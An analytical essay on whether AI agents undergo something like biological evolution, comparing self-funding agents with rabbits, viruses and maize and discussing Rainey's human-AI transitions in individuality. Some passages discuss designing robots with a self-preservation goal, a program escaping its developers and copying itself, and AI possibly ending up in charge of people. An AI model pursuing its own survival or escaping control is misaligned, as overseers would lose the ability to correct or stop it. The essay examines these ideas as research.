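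A rabbit didn't choose its goals either. Natural selection favoured rabbits that ate, hid and bred, and today's rabbits inherited those goals. If programs evolved for long enough with nobody choosing among them, their goals would come from a similar process, and Jaeger could no longer say that a person had set them. His case would then rest entirely on the fact that programs, unlike rabbits, don't make themselves.

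### Hunger and an empty account

Suppose an agent has $10 left and pays $2 a day for its server, while a rabbit has enough fat for five days. Within five days, the agent must get more money or it will stop running, and the rabbit must find food or it will die.

The rabbit's need for food comes from chemistry, because its proteins break down and replacing them takes energy. The agent's need is partly physical too, since a computer can't run without electricity, but a person decided that this program must pay for its electricity out of its own earnings. Electricity is therefore a closer counterpart to food than money is, and most programs use it without having to earn it.

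An agent's owner can remove its need for money, but a keeper can't remove a rabbit's need to eat. OpenLife treated an agent's budget as its metabolism and gave its agents an allowance, which in effect fed them. The researchers could also have deleted the rule that stops a bankrupt agent. An agent could then have run with a balance of minus $500 for as long as somebody else paid the bill.

Once a rabbit has starved to death, its cells start to break down and food can't revive it. An agent's files, however, may survive after it runs out of money. If someone has kept them, a payment a year later can restart the agent where it left off, on a different computer or on ten at once. Some organisms can also pause, and botanists have germinated a date seed that was about 2,000 years old, but the seed had to stay intact throughout and could grow into only one tree. A bankrupt program may still leave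 many descendants, so an observer who counted bankruptcies as deaths could underestimate its fitness.

The agent also makes very few of its own parts, whereas a rabbit grows its own organs. The agent can write code, keep notes and rent a bigger server, but it doesn't make chips. Often it doesn't even have a copy of the language model that produces its decisions, and instead pays another company for each use.

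The agent sustains itself in one sense, because its work earns the money that pays for the server it needs to keep working. A candle flame, one of Jaeger's examples of a non-living process that feeds on a supply of energy, does something similar. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and fuels the flame. But neither makes the parts it depends on, such as the wick or the server.

These differences don't prevent natural selection, which can work whether running out of resources is fatal because of chemistry or because of a rule a person made. But a person can change the rule, and programs that were thriving under the old one may fail the next day.

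### Viruses, tapeworms and maize

Many organisms depend completely on others, so it would be odd to count dependence only against machines. A virus has no metabolism and relies on the cell it infects to make all its parts, yet influenza evolves so fast that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food that their host has digested. Maize holds its seeds so tightly on the cob that it can hardly spread them without people, much as Butler's clover needed bees to reproduce.

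Maize has both kinds of need. Each plant needs water and light to live, whatever the price of maize. The variety also has to be profitable, because farmers stop sowing one that loses money, even if its plants are healthy. A self-funding agent's need for customers is like the variety's need for profit. The agent's only counterpart to the plant's need for water is the computer's need for electricity, and the computer would use electricity whichever program it ran.

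But none of these examples answers Jaeger's argument. A tapeworm gets its food from its host but uses it to build its own body. A virus is more like a program because neither builds itself, which is why many biologists don't count viruses as alive. Having descendants and getting hungry are also separable, since influenza does only the first and a mule only the second.

Jaeger thinks that physical systems can evolve in an open-ended way only if parents pass on a self-producing organisation to their offspring. Viruses needn't be an exception, because they evolve among cells that have such an organisation. Tierra's programs had no such organisation and their evolution levelled off, but this is weak support for Jaeger because Tierra was also a very simple world.

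### Machines with something to lose

Designers could try to give machines needs more like an animal's. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed building robots around homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal state within limits compatible with life. They suggested that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, to preserve itself, that underlies all its other goals.

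The robot would have a soft body full of sensors, so it could detect and repair a cut in its skin before the damage spread. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired has no use for feelings, which in animals signal that something needs attention. If the robot had to look after itself, it would need such signals, and it might invent ways of protecting itself that nobody had programmed. This doesn't settle whether the signals would feel like anything to the robot.

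Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, both neuroscientists, knew that a self-protecting robot might be dangerous. They proposed linking its feelings to those of others so that it would also have empathy. Nobody had built either the self-protection or the empathy, and the danger is easier to predict than whether empathy would prevent it. Drexler doesn't expect AI to have a survival instinct, mainly because no system has had to survive. That reason wouldn't apply to a robot whose designers had made survival its central problem.

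Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small part of the idea in software. They criticised earlier "homeostatic" machines for keeping some arbitrary number within a range, with no necessary link between the number and how well the machine worked. A bank balance is that kind of number. A starving animal gets weaker without anyone planning it, but an agent with $1 left writes as well as it did with $1,000 unless somebody has programmed it to economise, as Conway Research did with its automatons.

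Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its vulnerable internal state was its learning rate, which sets how much it changes its weights after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect on the rate. To decide, it tested how well it would classify recent images at each of the two rates. The researchers also repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every image of a 0 was labelled "nine" and every image of a 9 was labelled "zero".

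When the labels were never swapped, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the "needful" one. When they were swapped every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the "needful" one kept improving. Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can help a learner adapt.

It's doubtful that vulnerability caused the benefit. In the pseudocode Man and colleagues published, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it, not on what it is. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the 3 raises the learning rate, just as the network predicted. Even a mistake therefore produces only effects that the network has already tested. The benefit may have come simply from trying two learning rates and keeping the better one, which a program could do without needing anything. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with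 standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What would the evolving individual be?

The thing that evolves in AI could be a copy, a set of weights, a product line or a method. It could also be a person or a group of people together with the AI they use.

In several of Szathmáry's major transitions, separate things became parts of a new individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. After such a transition in individuality, the parts no longer reproduce independently, and selection acts on the whole. The parts may be relatives, like the cells of a body (a fraternal transition), or unrelated, like the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cell (an egalitarian transition).

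In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI could merge in a similar way. In passages that Bownds (2025) quotes in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI spread throughout society that advises people and coordinates what they do. It wouldn't need to copy itself, because economic and other competition could favour it for lasting and fitting into people's lives. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a system might reproduce and supply the energy while AI handled the information.

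The institute lists early signs, such as AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These show dependence, which isn't enough for a transition. Billions of people depend on wheat, and cultivated wheat depends on people, but the two reproduce separately, and children don't inherit a particular line of wheat from their parents.

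Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already considered how joint inheritance might start. He thinks that outside conditions can impose it on things that lack it. For example, bacteria in a pond might get enough oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy it sinks, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from. The spacing of the reeds therefore gives mats parents and offspring, although the bacteria have evolved no way of reproducing as a group.

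A law could do what the reeds do by requiring that every child receive a device loaded with what the parents' AI had learned from them. Each family's people and AI would then pass to the next generation together. Families already do some of this when they hand down phones and subscriptions.

Rainey also reports an experiment on what such outside rules can do. Researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they picked the 30 at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the mixtures closest to an even balance, both colours survived. Selection on whole groups can therefore restrain a member that would otherwise crowd out its partner. But this was artificial selection, and the researchers had to keep choosing. Partly on the basis of theoretical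 models, Rainey expects partners eventually to evolve ways of staying together without such help.

### Three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways AI might become part of a new individual. "Autogenic" means that the new part originates inside a lineage, as AI did among people, instead of joining it from outside.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Do people and AI reproduce jointly? |
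|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system shapes society | No; developers retrain and update it | No, though it changes which people do well |
| AI lineages become partners of people | Yes, independently at first | Yes, if the partnerships become stable and heritable |
| Children inherit AI from their parents | Only through transfer to the children | Yes |

Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the first route. In a borderline case, institutions would allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the people would reproduce, though their success would depend on the system.

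A part that originates within a lineage can also break away. Dogs carry a contagious tumour that began in the cells of one dog thousands of years ago. It now spreads from dog to dog, harming the dogs and evolving as a separate population. A program that escaped its developers and copied itself would be more like this tumour than a new organ.

The third route is the clearest example of joint reproduction, but it would be slow. Suppose that families with one kind of assistant have 10 per cent more children than other families, and that every child inherits the family's assistant. If 1 per cent of families have it at the start, it will take about 48 generations, or more than 1,200 years, to reach half of them. Developers, however, replace their models every year or so. If the children switch to the latest product instead, the better assistant may still spread, but because of its sales rather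 than the number of children in each family.

Rainey considers the objection that people have always passed on tools, so the same argument would apply to hammers. He largely accepts the comparison but says that AI can learn and respond as people use it, which should make people and AI depend on each other sooner. That could speed up changes within a lifetime, but it wouldn't shorten human generations, which limit how fast selection on families can work.

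### Companies as offspring

Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. That might change if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system to a new place, hire new people and get a company that resembled the first. Companies could then reproduce much faster than families, and copying the system would supply the reliable inheritance that Winter found missing from Friedman's account of firms.

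A delivery company could have an AI that plans the routes, sets the prices and trains the drivers. When a depot had saved enough, it would pay for another depot in the next town, which would start with a copy of the same AI. Depots whose AI settings brought in more money would open more depots. If each generation took a year, a variant with the same 10 per cent advantage would go from 1 per cent of depots to half in about 48 years. Earning money would lead directly to reproduction, and new depots would inherit the settings that had earned it.

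Rainey expects such companies to choose, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. But people and AI wouldn't quite be reproducing together, because each new depot would hire strangers and the drivers' children wouldn't inherit their jobs. The drivers would be more like the matter that, in Jonas's account, passes through an organism while its form stays the same. Because it would keep replacing its parts, the company would resemble a living thing more closely than a lone agent does. But it wouldn't make those parts, since other people would raise the drivers and factories would build the vans.

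Some researchers doubt that human groups become individuals in the biological sense. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions without any transition in individuality. Rainey shares this doubt about whole societies, which expand and replace one another but don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. Even if selection came to act on people and AI as one unit, that alone wouldn't give them a shared mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question about how the combined system would have to be organised.

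Rainey's gravest warning is that people might not be in charge. When two microbes merged into the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that people would be the nucleus in a merger with AI just because they built it. But a mitochondrion can reproduce only inside its cell, whereas people can still have children without any AI system, and a driver who dislikes the system's orders can still resign.
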